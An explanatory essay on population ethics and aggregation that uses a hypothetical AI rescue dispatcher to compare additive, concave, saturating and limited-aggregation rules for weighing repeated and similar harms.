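# How AI systems should weigh repeated and similar harms

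## The question and the terms needed to state it

Any person, public body or AI system that ranks outcomes needs a rule for how much worse an outcome becomes when the same or a similar harm happens again. Philosophers treat this question mostly within population axiology. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes the field as the study of when one state of affairs is better than another, where the two may differ in how many people ever live and in who they are. The simplest rule is to add the harms up. Several other rules have serious defenders, and they lead to different choices.

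Suppose an AI system dispatches the only heavy rescue crew in a region. It learns of two developing accidents and can send the crew to only one. Without the crew, a fire on a ferry will kill ten people, while a leak at a chemical plant has a one-in-four chance of killing a hundred and will otherwise kill nobody. If the hundred deaths were certain, the crew should go to the plant under any rule on which more deaths are worse. At one in four, the choice depends on how much worse a hundred deaths are than ten. The crew should go to the plant if they are ten times as bad, but to the ferry if they are only twice as bad.

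Risk analysts have faced this problem in practice. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* discusses proposals to make the social cost of an accident with N deaths proportional to N raised to some power α. On a common view, α is greater than 1, so one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. The paper rejects every such formula, partly because an accident also matters as a signal about the future. That objection concerns the consequences of the deaths, while the narrower question about repeated harms is how bad the deaths themselves are when knock-on effects are held equal.

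### Three cases that look alike

People speak of "the same harm again" in at least three situations. In the first, different people suffer the same kind of harm, as the ten people on the ferry do. Their ages, memories and last hours differ, and they share little more than a description such as "death by fire". In the second, the experiences themselves may be very similar, as when two patients with similar temperaments go through the same painful procedure. The third and most extreme case is identical copies, which are instances that match in every qualitative respect, such as two runs of the same deterministic simulated mind on the same inputs.

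A forum post, *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling*, uses two thought experiments to pull these apart. In one, a god rewinds a deterministic universe and watches somebody's worst ten minutes again. In the other, a transporter makes a copy of a traveller and destroys the original, either within a tiny fraction of a nanosecond or after a full day, by which time the two have become different people. The author's intuitions suggest that the total moral weight of N individuals stays constant if they are identical, grows in proportion to N if they are wholly unique, and grows more slowly than N if they are very similar. (By the end of the post the author has talked himself or herself out of this.)

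Identical copies also raise the question of how many experiences exist, which the other two cases do not. Ten ferry passengers undoubtedly have ten experiences. But Bostrom (2006) points out in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in the same state, though distinct lumps of matter, might produce either two experiences that feel the same or only one. An agent must therefore settle how many experiences the copies have before deciding how much each one counts. It could consistently hold that there are two and that the second counts for less.

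For these reasons, a conclusion about one case does not carry over to another. Someone can think that replaying a recorded mind adds nothing bad to the world and still believe that ten deaths on a ferry are ten times as bad as one.

### Additive, concave and bounded valuations

An instance is one occurrence of a harm or experience, and its type is the qualitative kind it belongs to. Let V(n) be the disvalue, or badness, of n equally severe instances of one type, so a higher V(n) means a worse outcome.

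A valuation is additive if the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its instances, so that n equal harms are n times as bad as one. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the general form for populations:

V(X) = Σ X(w) · f(w)

Here X(w) is the number of individuals at welfare level w, and f(w) is what each of them contributes. The function f can take almost any shape. It can make one torture worse than a million pinpricks, or give extra weight to people who are already badly off, and the valuation remains additive as long as each individual's contribution does not depend on how many others there are. The shape of f reflects how severe a harm is for one person, while the dispute about repetition is over whether each additional instance of a harm counts as much as the last.

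Marginal disvalue is the amount by which the outcome worsens when one more instance occurs. Greaves uses "contributive value" for the corresponding difference that one extra person's existence makes to the value of the world. As instances accumulate, marginal disvalue stays constant under an additive valuation and shrinks under a concave one. The table compares an additive rule with two concave ones.

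| Number of equal harms | V = n | V = ln(1+n) | V = n/(n+10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.62 | 0.91 |

Multiplying a whole column by a constant would change no choice, so values can be compared only within a column. A hundred harms are ten times as bad as ten in the first column, 1.9 times as bad in the second, and 1.8 times as bad in the third. The hundred-and-first harm adds as much as the first under V = n, about 1/70 as much under the logarithm, and 1/111 as much under V = n/(n+10).

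The two concave rules look alike at these sizes but diverge at larger ones. The logarithm grows without limit, passing 20 at around 485 million harms. The third rule never reaches 1, and is at 0.99999 after a million harms. The third rule saturates, meaning that its marginal value falls towards zero and its total approaches a limit. The logarithm's marginal value also falls towards zero, but the logarithm does not saturate because its total has no limit.

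A valuation is bounded if there is a best and a worst possible value that no outcome can pass. Saturation within each type does not guarantee this, because endless new types could raise the total without limit. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) sets out a bounded theory, so it also requires the ceilings of all the types to have a finite sum.

The total disvalue then depends on how finely an agent sorts harms into types. Forethought sorts experiences by features such as their emotional quality, complexity and content, but not by level of welfare. If n deaths of the same type have a disvalue of V = n/(n+10), a hundred deaths of one type have a disvalue of 0.91. If each death is of a different type, each adds 0.09 and the total is 9.1, exactly a hundred times the disvalue of one death. A saturating rule therefore gives the same results as an additive one for ordinary accidents when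 the types are fine enough, but very different results when they are coarse.

### Expected value and attitudes to risk

The rescue crew's choice involved a probability, and the standard way to handle one is expected value: the average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it, with utility U as the measure of value, as

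EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where o ranges over outcomes and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent performs act A. Where the numbers measure badness, the agent looks for the act with the lowest total. Neglecting the plant has an expected disvalue of a quarter of V(100), and neglecting the ferry has one of V(10). Under V = n that is 25 against 10, and the crew goes to the plant. Under the logarithm it is 1.15 against 2.40, under the bounded rule 0.23 against 0.50, and both send it to the ferry.

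Which option has the higher expected value can depend on the spacing of the values assigned to outcomes, as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely. If staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

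A concave valuation of numbers is for this reason also an attitude to risk. Consider a choice between two options:

- Ten people die for certain.
- A hundred people die with probability 0.1, and otherwise nobody dies.

Each option has an expected toll of ten deaths, so the additive rule rates them equally bad. The logarithmic rule gives 2.40 for the certain loss and 0.46 for the gamble, and the bounded rule gives 0.50 and 0.09, so both rate the gamble as much less bad. For the two options to be equally bad, the chance of a hundred deaths would have to rise to about 52% under the logarithmic rule, or 55% under the bounded rule.

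If each further death adds less badness than the last, then a small chance of many deaths looks better than a smaller number of certain deaths when the expected number is the same. Readers who know concave functions from economics may expect the opposite, because diminishing value in goods produces caution, since the last units gained matter less than the first units lost. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further ducat is worth less to a person as that person grows richer, so it makes sense for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000.

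An agent can keep the concave valuation and reject that willingness to gamble only by changing the expected-value rule. Philosophers have proposed such changes. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, lists aversion to risk among four main challenges to the standard theory.

The forum post on non-linear scaling links numbers and probabilities in a different way. Its author asks why a 99% chance should outweigh a 1% chance if identical copies together count as one and a 99% chance is like 99 out of 100 near-identical parallel worlds. The puzzle depends on reading probabilities as counts of things that exist, so an agent that treats them as degrees of belief about a single world does not face it.

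### Background populations and separability

The calculations for the rescue crew applied V only to the deaths at stake. A rule may also count the people who die in accidents whatever the dispatcher does. Tarsney and Thomas use the term "background population" for those who exist under either option. This could include past generations, animals and distant aliens, as well as living people whom the choice does not affect.

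Suppose that a thousand similar deaths have already happened and that V applies to the total. The recommendation under the additive rule stays the same. Under V = n/(n+10), the ten ferry deaths now add 0.000097, and a quarter of what the hundred plant deaths would add is 0.000223, so the crew should now go to the plant. The recommendation under the logarithm changes in the same way. This happens because a short stretch far along a smooth concave curve is nearly straight, which makes the rule nearly additive there. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other non-additive rules, including average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. These rules agree with an additive counterpart once the background is large enough.

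Separability is the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on people or events that are the same in both. In symbols, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. This principle explains why many people would think an advisor was confused if the advisor had to know how many people died last year before choosing between the ferry and the plant.

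The usual example is a couple deciding whether to have a child. Under average utilitarianism, the answer could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since their welfare affects whether the child would raise or lower the average. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) trace the objection to Jeff McMahan and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit. They also point out that some violations of separability are much easier to accept. For example, a person who cares about equality within a community may reasonably ask how well off the child's neighbours will be.

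Any saturating rule must violate separability, even when no uncertainty is involved. Take two types of harm, one twice as grave as the other, each with its own curve of the form n/(n+10). If nobody else suffers either, one grave harm adds 0.18 and one mild harm adds 0.09, so the grave one is worse. If a hundred grave harms have already occurred, another adds only 0.0016, while a mild one still adds 0.09, so the ranking reverses. Different numbers would only delay the reversal, because if the marginal disvalue of one type falls towards zero, it must eventually drop below the disvalue of any fixed harm of another type.

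Forethought openly accepts this. An outcome is varied only if some things in it differ from others, so a rule that gives weight to variety must consider how those things relate to each other. Tarsney and colleagues report a theorem that full separability implies an additive valuation, given four further assumptions: every pair of outcomes is comparable, it does not matter who occupies which position, making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement, and small changes in welfare do not cause jumps in the ranking.

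A saturating rule can still keep a different kind of separability, the one built into expected value. Under the sure-thing principle, which the encyclopedia's entry on rivals attributes to Leonard Savage, a preference between two acts should ignore any possible state of the world in which both acts have the same result. The principle applies to alternative possibilities, only one of which will come about, so it doesn't cover the Egyptians and the child, who both exist.

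### The positions

On the additive view, every instance counts in full, however many there are. Under limited aggregation, harms to different people can together outweigh a graver harm only if they are close enough to it in seriousness, so, for example, no number of headaches could outweigh a death. A third view counts identical copies once but does not discount harms to different people. A fourth measures an outcome's value by the information it contains, for instance by its description length, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. On the Saturation View and its relatives, each further instance counts for less as the number of similar instances grows.

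These views agree about the ferry and the plant more often than the table might suggest. The victims are not copies of one another, so a rule that counts copies once still counts every death. Limited aggregation also allows the deaths to be added, because one death is as serious as another. Forethought's preferred version of saturation is close to additive until the number of very similar experiences becomes large, and a hundred deaths in one accident would probably be far too few to reach that point.

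## The case for counting every instance in full

On the additive view, a harm matters because of what it does to the person who suffers it. The tenth passenger to die on the ferry loses as much as she would have if she had died alone. Additive theorists argue that her death therefore makes the outcome worse by just as much. The same is true of the other nine deaths, so ten deaths are ten times as bad as one. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, is the most familiar rule of this kind.

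Even if the tenth passenger to die loses as much as the first, it takes a further argument to show that her death makes the outcome worse by as much. Someone who thinks that disvalue levels off can accept the first claim and deny the second. Additive theorists usually defend the second claim by appealing to separability, the principle that how much her death adds to the badness of the outcome does not depend on what happens to other people.

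### The additivity theorem

The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) consider rules for ranking complete histories of the universe in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*. In each history, a number represents the lifetime welfare of each person who ever lives, with zero for a life no better or worse than one without experiences. The ranking must cover every pair of histories, contain no cycles, and meet five other conditions.

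| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | With the same people in both outcomes, equal welfare for each makes the outcomes equally good, and a gain for someone with no loss to anyone is an improvement | Levelling down; giving weight to anything besides welfare |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who has which welfare level | Favouring particular people |
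| Continuity | With the same people, small changes in welfare cause no jumps in the ranking | Absolute priority for the worst off |
| Existence of critical levels | For any population, there is some welfare level at which one more person makes the outcome neither better nor worse | Treating more people as always better, or always worse |
| Existence independence | The ranking of two outcomes would be the same if people who are equally well off in both had never existed | Average utilitarianism; saturation |

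Existence independence is the separability principle applied to people. The only rules that meet all five conditions rank outcomes by

W = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)]

where uᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i, g is a continuous increasing function, and α is the critical level: the welfare at which an extra person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. Total utilitarianism is the case where g(u) = u and α = 0.

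The proof starts with outcomes that contain the same people. Suppose a small loss to Ann exactly offsets a small gain to Ben. By independence it would still do so whatever Cal's welfare was, as long as Cal is equally well off either way. Ann's loss can then serve as a measuring rod: it marks off Ben's welfare scale in steps of equal value, and one of Ben's steps can mark off Ann's scale and Cal's in turn. Continuity guarantees that the steps can match exactly, and Pareto that each step up is an improvement. Comparing two outcomes now means counting steps up and steps down, which is addition. By anonymity the marks fall in the same places for everyone, so a single function g is enough. (The argument needs at least three people, which is why Cal is there.)

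Independence also implies that the critical level is the same for every population. Suppose that adding Dee at welfare c leaves some outcome exactly as good as before, so that c is the critical level there. Everyone else is equally well off with or without her, so their number and welfare cannot affect the comparison, and adding her at c to any other population must also leave it exactly as good. We can therefore compare populations of different sizes by adding people at the critical level to the smaller one until the sizes match, then comparing total welfare. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley compares one person at welfare 5 with three people at welfare 2. If the critical level is 0, the totals are 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the three-person population is better. If it is 4, the totals are 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 and 6, so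 the one-person population is better.

α cancels out for people who exist whatever the agent does. A harm that lowers someone's welfare from u to u − h subtracts g(u) − g(u − h) from the total, however many others suffer. If g is the square root, a fall from 100 to 81 subtracts 1, and so does a fall from 25 to 16. The person who started worse off loses less welfare, but the loss counts equally. Ten harms of either kind therefore subtract 10.

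The theorem is about people and takes their number as given, so it doesn't settle whether one person's tenth headache adds as much to her misery as her first, or whether two identical copies are two people. It is also not neutral about variety, because strong Pareto implies that a world of varied lives and a world of uniform ones are equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both. Someone who values variety will reject that condition as well as independence, so they have no reason to think the proof refutes their view.

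### From a ranking to "ten times as bad"

The theorem only concerns how to rank outcomes that are certain. It implies that a hundred deaths are worse than ten, but not that they are ten times as bad, because any increasing function of W gives the same ranking. A dispatcher could accept all five conditions, measure how bad an outcome is by the logarithm of its total loss, and still send the crew to the ferry.

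To rule this out, additive theorists appeal to each person's own risk. In the earlier choice between ten certain deaths and a one-in-ten chance of a hundred, suppose that the hundred people at risk all live beside the chemical plant and that the ten would be picked from them by lot. Each resident then has a one-in-ten chance of death under either policy. If policies that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, an agent that follows expected value must set V(10) equal to 0.1 × V(100), which makes a hundred deaths exactly ten times as bad as ten. A logarithmic rule implies that the gamble is much better, even though it doesn't lower any resident's risk of death.

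John Harsanyi turned this idea into a theorem in 1955. He assumed that both the individuals and the social evaluator rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that the evaluator is indifferent whenever every individual is. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. A critic can reply that the pattern of outcomes matters as well as each person's prospects. The lottery is certain to leave ten people dead and ninety alive, while under the other policy everyone shares the same fate. Economists still argue about how much such proofs assume. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) uses a combination of assumptions meant to be weaker to give a new derivation of a family of rules that includes maximising expected total welfare. All these rules count harm in proportion to its size, without limit, so tiny chances of vast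 harm can dominate a decision, a problem known as fanaticism.

### The Egyptology objection

The theorem relies mostly on existence independence. The main argument for that condition is the one about the couple and the ancient Egyptians, which philosophers call the Egyptology objection to non-additive rules.

Blackorby and colleagues discuss a case adapted from Parfit. A parent has a disabled child whose lifetime welfare will be 0 without extra resources. If the parent spends the resources on this child, the parent's welfare is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent's welfare is 6, the first child's is 0 and the second child's is 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, and nothing the parent does can change how his life went.

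| Euclid's welfare | Average if the parent helps the first child | Average if the parent has a second child |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| −10 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Under average utilitarianism, the parent should help the existing child if Euclid was happy and have another child if he was wretched. Under an additive rule, Euclid's happiness makes no difference. But total utilitarianism favours having the second child, because the family's total welfare would be 12 rather than 11, and many people find that conclusion wrong. Helping the first child is better only if the critical level is above 1.

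Distance in space raises the same problem as distance in time. Blackorby and colleagues imagine colonists who settle a planet around a distant star and lose all contact with Earth. Without existence independence, the colonists might need to know how many people live on Earth, and how well they live, to settle a question that affects only the colonists, and they would have no way to find out.

People who find the objection convincing only where it concerns the dead may still be conceding a great deal. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) models people with birth dates and lifespans, and uses an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. Together with the paper's other assumptions, this axiom leads to the same critical-level family and rules out giving welfare less weight just because it comes later.

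Defenders of averaging have tried other ways to exclude the dead from the calculation. One proposal averages welfare within separate groups, such as everyone born in a given period, and adds up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues accept that this avoids a narrow version of the objection, but argue that slightly modified versions are about as serious, because how much a new person adds to the total still depends on who else is in the group.

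Another proposal is to average only over people in the agent's causal future. Tarsney and Thomas show how this can bring two agents with identical values into conflict. Ada acts first and must create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before Ben acts, or one person at −1, who will live on into Ben's time. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ada created the person at 0, Ben will choose the one person at 6, because 6 is a higher average than 5. If she created the person at −1, Ben will choose the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ada foresees this and must choose between averages of 3 and 3.5, so she creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred that Ada create the person at 0 and Ben create the three at 5.

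### When the background is large

Average utilitarianism shows why a large background population brings many non-additive rules close to additive ones. Suppose N people exist anyway with an average welfare of c, and an agent adds n more. The average changes by

Σ (wᵢ − c) / (N + n)

where wᵢ is the welfare of each added person. The top of this fraction is the critical-level sum, with c as the critical level. When N is very large, the bottom is almost the same for every option, so the top decides the ranking.

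Take a background with an average welfare of 0, and compare adding one person at −20 with adding a hundred people at −2.

| Background population | Average after adding one person at −20 | Average after adding a hundred at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −2 |
| 10 | −1.82 | −1.82 |
| 100 | −0.198 | −1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.0000200 | −0.000200 |

With no background population, the single miserable life is ten times as bad as the hundred mildly bad lives. The two options are equally bad with a background population of ten. With a background population of a million, the hundred lives are ten times as bad as the single one, matching the ratio of total welfare lost, 200 to 20.

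Tarsney and Thomas prove results of this kind for several families of rules.

| Rule | How it ranks outcomes | What it converges to |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | By average welfare | A critical-level rule, with the background average as the critical level |
| Variable value views | By average welfare times a factor that levels off as the population grows | The same |
| Two-factor egalitarianism | By total or average welfare, minus a penalty for inequality | An additive rule whose g depends on how welfare is spread in the background |
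| Rank-discounting with a floor | By a sum in which better-off people weigh less, but never less than some fixed positive amount | Total utilitarianism, if nobody at stake is worse off than the worst off in the background |

Geometric rank-discounting does not become additive in the ordinary sense as the background population grows. It orders people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight, so the weights shrink towards zero. As more background people fall between two people in this order, the ratio of those two people's weights grows without limit. The rule therefore approaches absolute priority for the worse off, which is still separable. With enough people already at welfare 100, adding two people at 99 is better under the rule than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. Tarsney and Thomas treat such results as a reason to doubt the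 rule.

A rule for repeated harms becomes additive against a large background only if the disvalue of each further harm falls slowly enough. A thousand earlier deaths made V = n/(n+10) almost straight, and the crew went to the plant. Suppose instead that each further death counts for 90% as much as the one before. Ten deaths then count 6.5 times as much as the first, and a hundred count 10 times as much. A thousand earlier deaths shrink both figures in the same proportion, so the crew goes to the ferry however many people have already died.

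As instances accumulate and the curve straightens, the rule becomes additive for small changes, but it may still count victims of different types of harm unequally because the curve's slope can differ between types. For example, let V = n/(n+10) for each of two equally grave types, where n is the number of instances. If one type has a thousand past instances and the other has a hundred, the next instance of the rarer type counts about 84 times as much as the next instance of the more common one.

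Actual background populations are probably enormous. By Tarsney and Thomas's deliberately low estimate, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people alive today. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons still leaves about 10¹³. Whether that is enough to make average utilitarianism agree with its additive counterpart depends on the stakes. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that avoiding a catastrophe would allow 10¹⁷ future people to live, at twice the present generation's average welfare, and that background welfare averages zero. With no background, average utilitarianism would support giving up about two parts in a hundred million of present welfare for a one-in-a-hundred-million cut in the risk. With a background of 10¹³, it would support giving up about 0.004%, and with 10²⁰, about 20%, the same as the additive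 view. A background of 10²⁰ roughly matches a count of all past vertebrates, or a thousand alien civilisations.

This gives the additive theorist a practical conclusion that does not depend on treating separability as a basic principle. An average utilitarian still has to estimate how well the background population lives, because its average welfare sets the critical level. If most of that population is small wild animals that die young, the critical level may be slightly below zero, and adding mildly miserable lives would count as an improvement.

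### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit also raised the best-known objection to additive rules in population ethics. According to the Repugnant Conclusion, for any population of people with wonderful lives, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this because it ranks populations by their total welfare. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of a trillion, and slightly more than a trillion people at welfare 1 have a higher total. The counterpart for bad lives, which Thornley calls the Mirrored Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any population of people with awful lives, there is a worse one in which everyone's life is only barely worse than nothing.

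Blackorby and colleagues avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by setting the critical level above zero, so that adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse. This implies what Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that a population of people whose lives are worth living can be worse than a population of people whose lives are not. With a critical level of 30, one person at −30 contributes −60, while four people at 10 contribute −80. Blackorby and colleagues accept this, pointing out that their rule already counts adding each person at 10 as a change for the worse, and that the problem doesn't affect which option is best whenever some available option has an average above the critical level. Greaves describes the remaining dilemma, in which a low critical level permits a close relative of the Repugnant Conclusion, with lives just above that level, and a high one condemns creating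 people whose lives are quite good.

Another reply is that the Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant perhaps because people assume that a life barely worth living is hardly different from one barely not worth living. Thornley, following Broome and Rabinowicz, observes that if a wide range of lives is neither good nor bad, lives just above the range are much better than lives just below it. The conclusion is then easier to accept. But a wide neutral range usually leaves some populations incomparable, which means giving up the complete ranking that the additivity theorem assumes.

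The additive theorist can also argue that rules that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have other implications that are hard to accept. If two people have welfare levels of 6 and −14, average utilitarianism counts adding a third at −2 as an improvement, because it raises the average. Geometrism, which Theodore Sider constructed as a counterexample and did not endorse, avoids the conclusion by giving the most weight to the best off among people with good lives. Under that rule, moving 40 units of welfare from someone at 100 to someone at 20 makes things worse, though both end up at 60. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no rule can simultaneously satisfy their basic conditions, rank outcomes independently of the welfare of unaffected people, never favour adding a life not worth living, and avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions.

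Tarsney and Thomas's convergence results strengthen this reply. If a large background population has an average welfare of zero, average utilitarianism implies that adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of wonderful ones. If the background average is positive, it implies that adding people with lives worth living can be worse than adding people with terrible lives. An additive rule like the one in the theorem implies only one of the two original conclusions, whereas average and variable value views imply close analogues of both. These views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only when applied to whole worlds, which nobody is ever in a position to choose.

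A separate complaint remains, that total utilitarianism gives no weight to variety and so could favour endless repetition of a single kind of life (the monoculture problem). A more direct objection concerns harms to people who exist anyway, and choosing a different critical level cannot meet it. A death on the ferry shortens a life without removing it from the count, so the critical level α cancels when we compare outcomes. The same is true of the smallest harms. If each speck of dust in someone's eye adds the same small amount of disvalue, then enough of them are worse than one person's torture.

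## The view that only comparable harms add up

The conclusion about torture depends on adding up harms to different people, which some philosophers think is a mistake. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. Six strangers will die without it. One, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone an even chance of survival. He would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

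Taurek reasons that a loss matters because of what it means to the person who suffers it. If the five die, none of them loses more than David would have lost. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. Additive theorists also start from what each person loses, but unlike Taurek, they conclude that losses to different people can be added together.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that we already understand sums of suffering within one life. Someone can judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, meaning that they would involve more suffering. "Worse" means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each. No one person feels the total, but nobody feels fifty successive headaches at once either. Taurek could still claim that more people's pain is more pain but makes the outcome no worse, though Parfit thinks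 almost nobody would accept that. Parfit also denies that equal concern requires flipping a coin to decide whom to help, since more people count for more precisely because each person counts for one.

Taurek also argues that a third party may do whatever David may do, and that David would be permitted to keep the drug if it were his. Parfit answers that such permissions belong to the person who would bear the loss. Perhaps a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it does not follow that a bystander with nothing to lose may let the stranger die to save the man's arm.

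Even Taurek allows numbers to count when people share a resource. A Coast Guard captain may have a duty to evacuate the larger group on an island if the islanders would all have agreed to that policy before knowing where they would be. The rescue crew from the ferry example could be such a resource. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 110 people at risk would have a 23% chance of dying if the crew went to the ferry, and a 9% chance if it went to the plant. As Taurek says, the agreement breaks down when some people already know that they live in the smaller settlement.

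### Relevant claims

Most philosophers who resist full aggregation would still save five lives rather than one. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known case for a middle position. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can either free him now by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, we must justify our actions to each person separately, and no viewer could justify an hour of agony to Jones by pointing to fifteen minutes of missed football.

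Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, develops this kind of judgment into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Each person at risk has a claim to help, which is stronger the more she stands to lose and the worse off she is. The agent should satisfy the group of claims with the greatest total strength, but it counts a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it. For a group A, the total is

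S(A) = Σ sᵢ, summed over members of A with sᵢ ≥ t(s*)

where sᵢ is the strength of person i's claim, s* is the strongest claim that competes with the group's, and t(s*) is the weakest claim still relevant to it. Enough people facing permanent confinement to bed can outweigh one death under this rule. A headache falls below t(s*) when the competing claim is a death, so a million headaches contribute nothing.

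Voorhoeve locates the cut-off by asking how much weight a person may give to her own interests. If she may save her own arm rather than a stranger's life, the loss of an arm is relevant to a death. She may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so neither she nor anyone else with a headache has a complaint when a third party ignores their headaches and saves him. Taurek relied on the same permission, but Voorhoeve uses it only to test whether a claim is serious enough to count. The agent still has to add up the claims that pass.

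Parfit offers a rival explanation of the intuition behind such rules. The person facing the gravest harm would often also end up worst off, so people may be giving priority to the worst off. To separate the two explanations, he asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. Anyone we don't help ends up blind and arthritic. Someone who would help the many in this case was probably responding to how badly off people would be rather than to the gap between the harms.

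Parfit also distinguishes how urgent a claim is from how bad an outcome is. An agent could believe both that it ought to save Jones and that the viewers' combined disappointment is the worse outcome. On this view, limited aggregation is a rule about whom to help. It does not imply that each additional headache adds less badness, or that there is a limit to how bad a million headaches can be.

### Torture and dust specks

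In a 2007 blog post, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion levels high. Yudkowsky set aside whether so many victims could all be distinct and concluded that the specks are worse.

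The main argument for his answer moves from torture to specks by small steps. It needs three premises:

- For every harm along the way, some number of slightly milder harms is worse than one instance of it.
- These trades scale up, so that if a thousand milder harms are worse than one graver harm, a million are worse than a thousand of the graver ones.
- "Worse than" is transitive: if X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.

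Suppose each step halves the length of the torture and multiplies the number of victims by ten. After 31 steps, 10³¹ people suffer for less than a second each. Suppose another thousand steps then reduce the intensity of the pain to that of a speck, and each step multiplies the number of victims by a million. The total is now 10⁶⁰³¹ people, a number with about six thousand digits. A tower of 3s only four levels high has 3.6 trillion digits, and Yudkowsky's number is a far taller tower, so it is large enough for a longer or more cautious sequence.

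Alastair Norcross had used the same style of argument in the 1990s to conclude that enough headaches outweigh a life. Schönherr (2017) lists Voorhoeve, Dale Dorsey and Larry Temkin among those who argue against that conclusion.

Additive theorists accept all three premises and give up the judgment that no number of specks could be worse than torture. They can add that nobody has a reliable intuition about 3↑↑↑3 of anything. Taurek rejects the small trades because he denies that greater numbers can outweigh even an equal harm. One could also reject one of the trades by saying that pains below some threshold are bad for the sufferer but don't make the outcome worse. As Parfit puts it, "No number of zeroes could amount to one." But two almost indistinguishable pains must then fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

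Limited aggregationists usually accept the small trades and reject transitivity, at least for choices about whom to help. Neighbouring harms are relevant to each other, but the ends of the sequence are not. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, gives a compact example of the result:

- Saving 20 arms takes priority over saving one life.
- Saving 400 fingers takes priority over saving 20 arms.
- Saving one life takes priority over saving any number of fingers.

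No assignment of values to the three outcomes can reproduce these choices, because each option loses to another. When all three are available, Voorhoeve's rule excludes the fingers because a life is at stake, so the agent saves the arms. If saving the life then becomes impossible, under the rule the agent should switch from the arms to the fingers, although nothing about either has changed. Additive theorists regard this switch as a sign of confusion. Limited aggregationists reply that what a person can reasonably ask for depends on who else needs help.

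### Horton's objection

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argues that limited aggregation goes wrong when groups contain a mixture of harms. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the problem with hospital wards. He assumes that two harms of each kind are as bad as one of the next kind up, and that a harm is relevant to any harm at most two levels above it. The wards compare as follows, with a lost finger counted as 1.

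| Ward | Patients | Total strength of claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 person dying | 8 |
| B | 5 people losing a limb | 10 |
| C | 100 people facing paraplegia | 400 |
| D | 1,000 people losing a finger | 1,000 |

A hospital that can help only A or D should choose A, because harm to fingers is irrelevant when a life is at stake. Now suppose the patients from C join A and those from B join D. Some versions of limited aggregation match the death against the five limbs, and the paraplegia against the fingers. The limbs outweigh the death by 10 to 8, and the fingers outweigh the paraplegia by 1,000 to 400. The hospital therefore switches to D's side, even though A's side gained more patients, with worse injuries, than D's side did.

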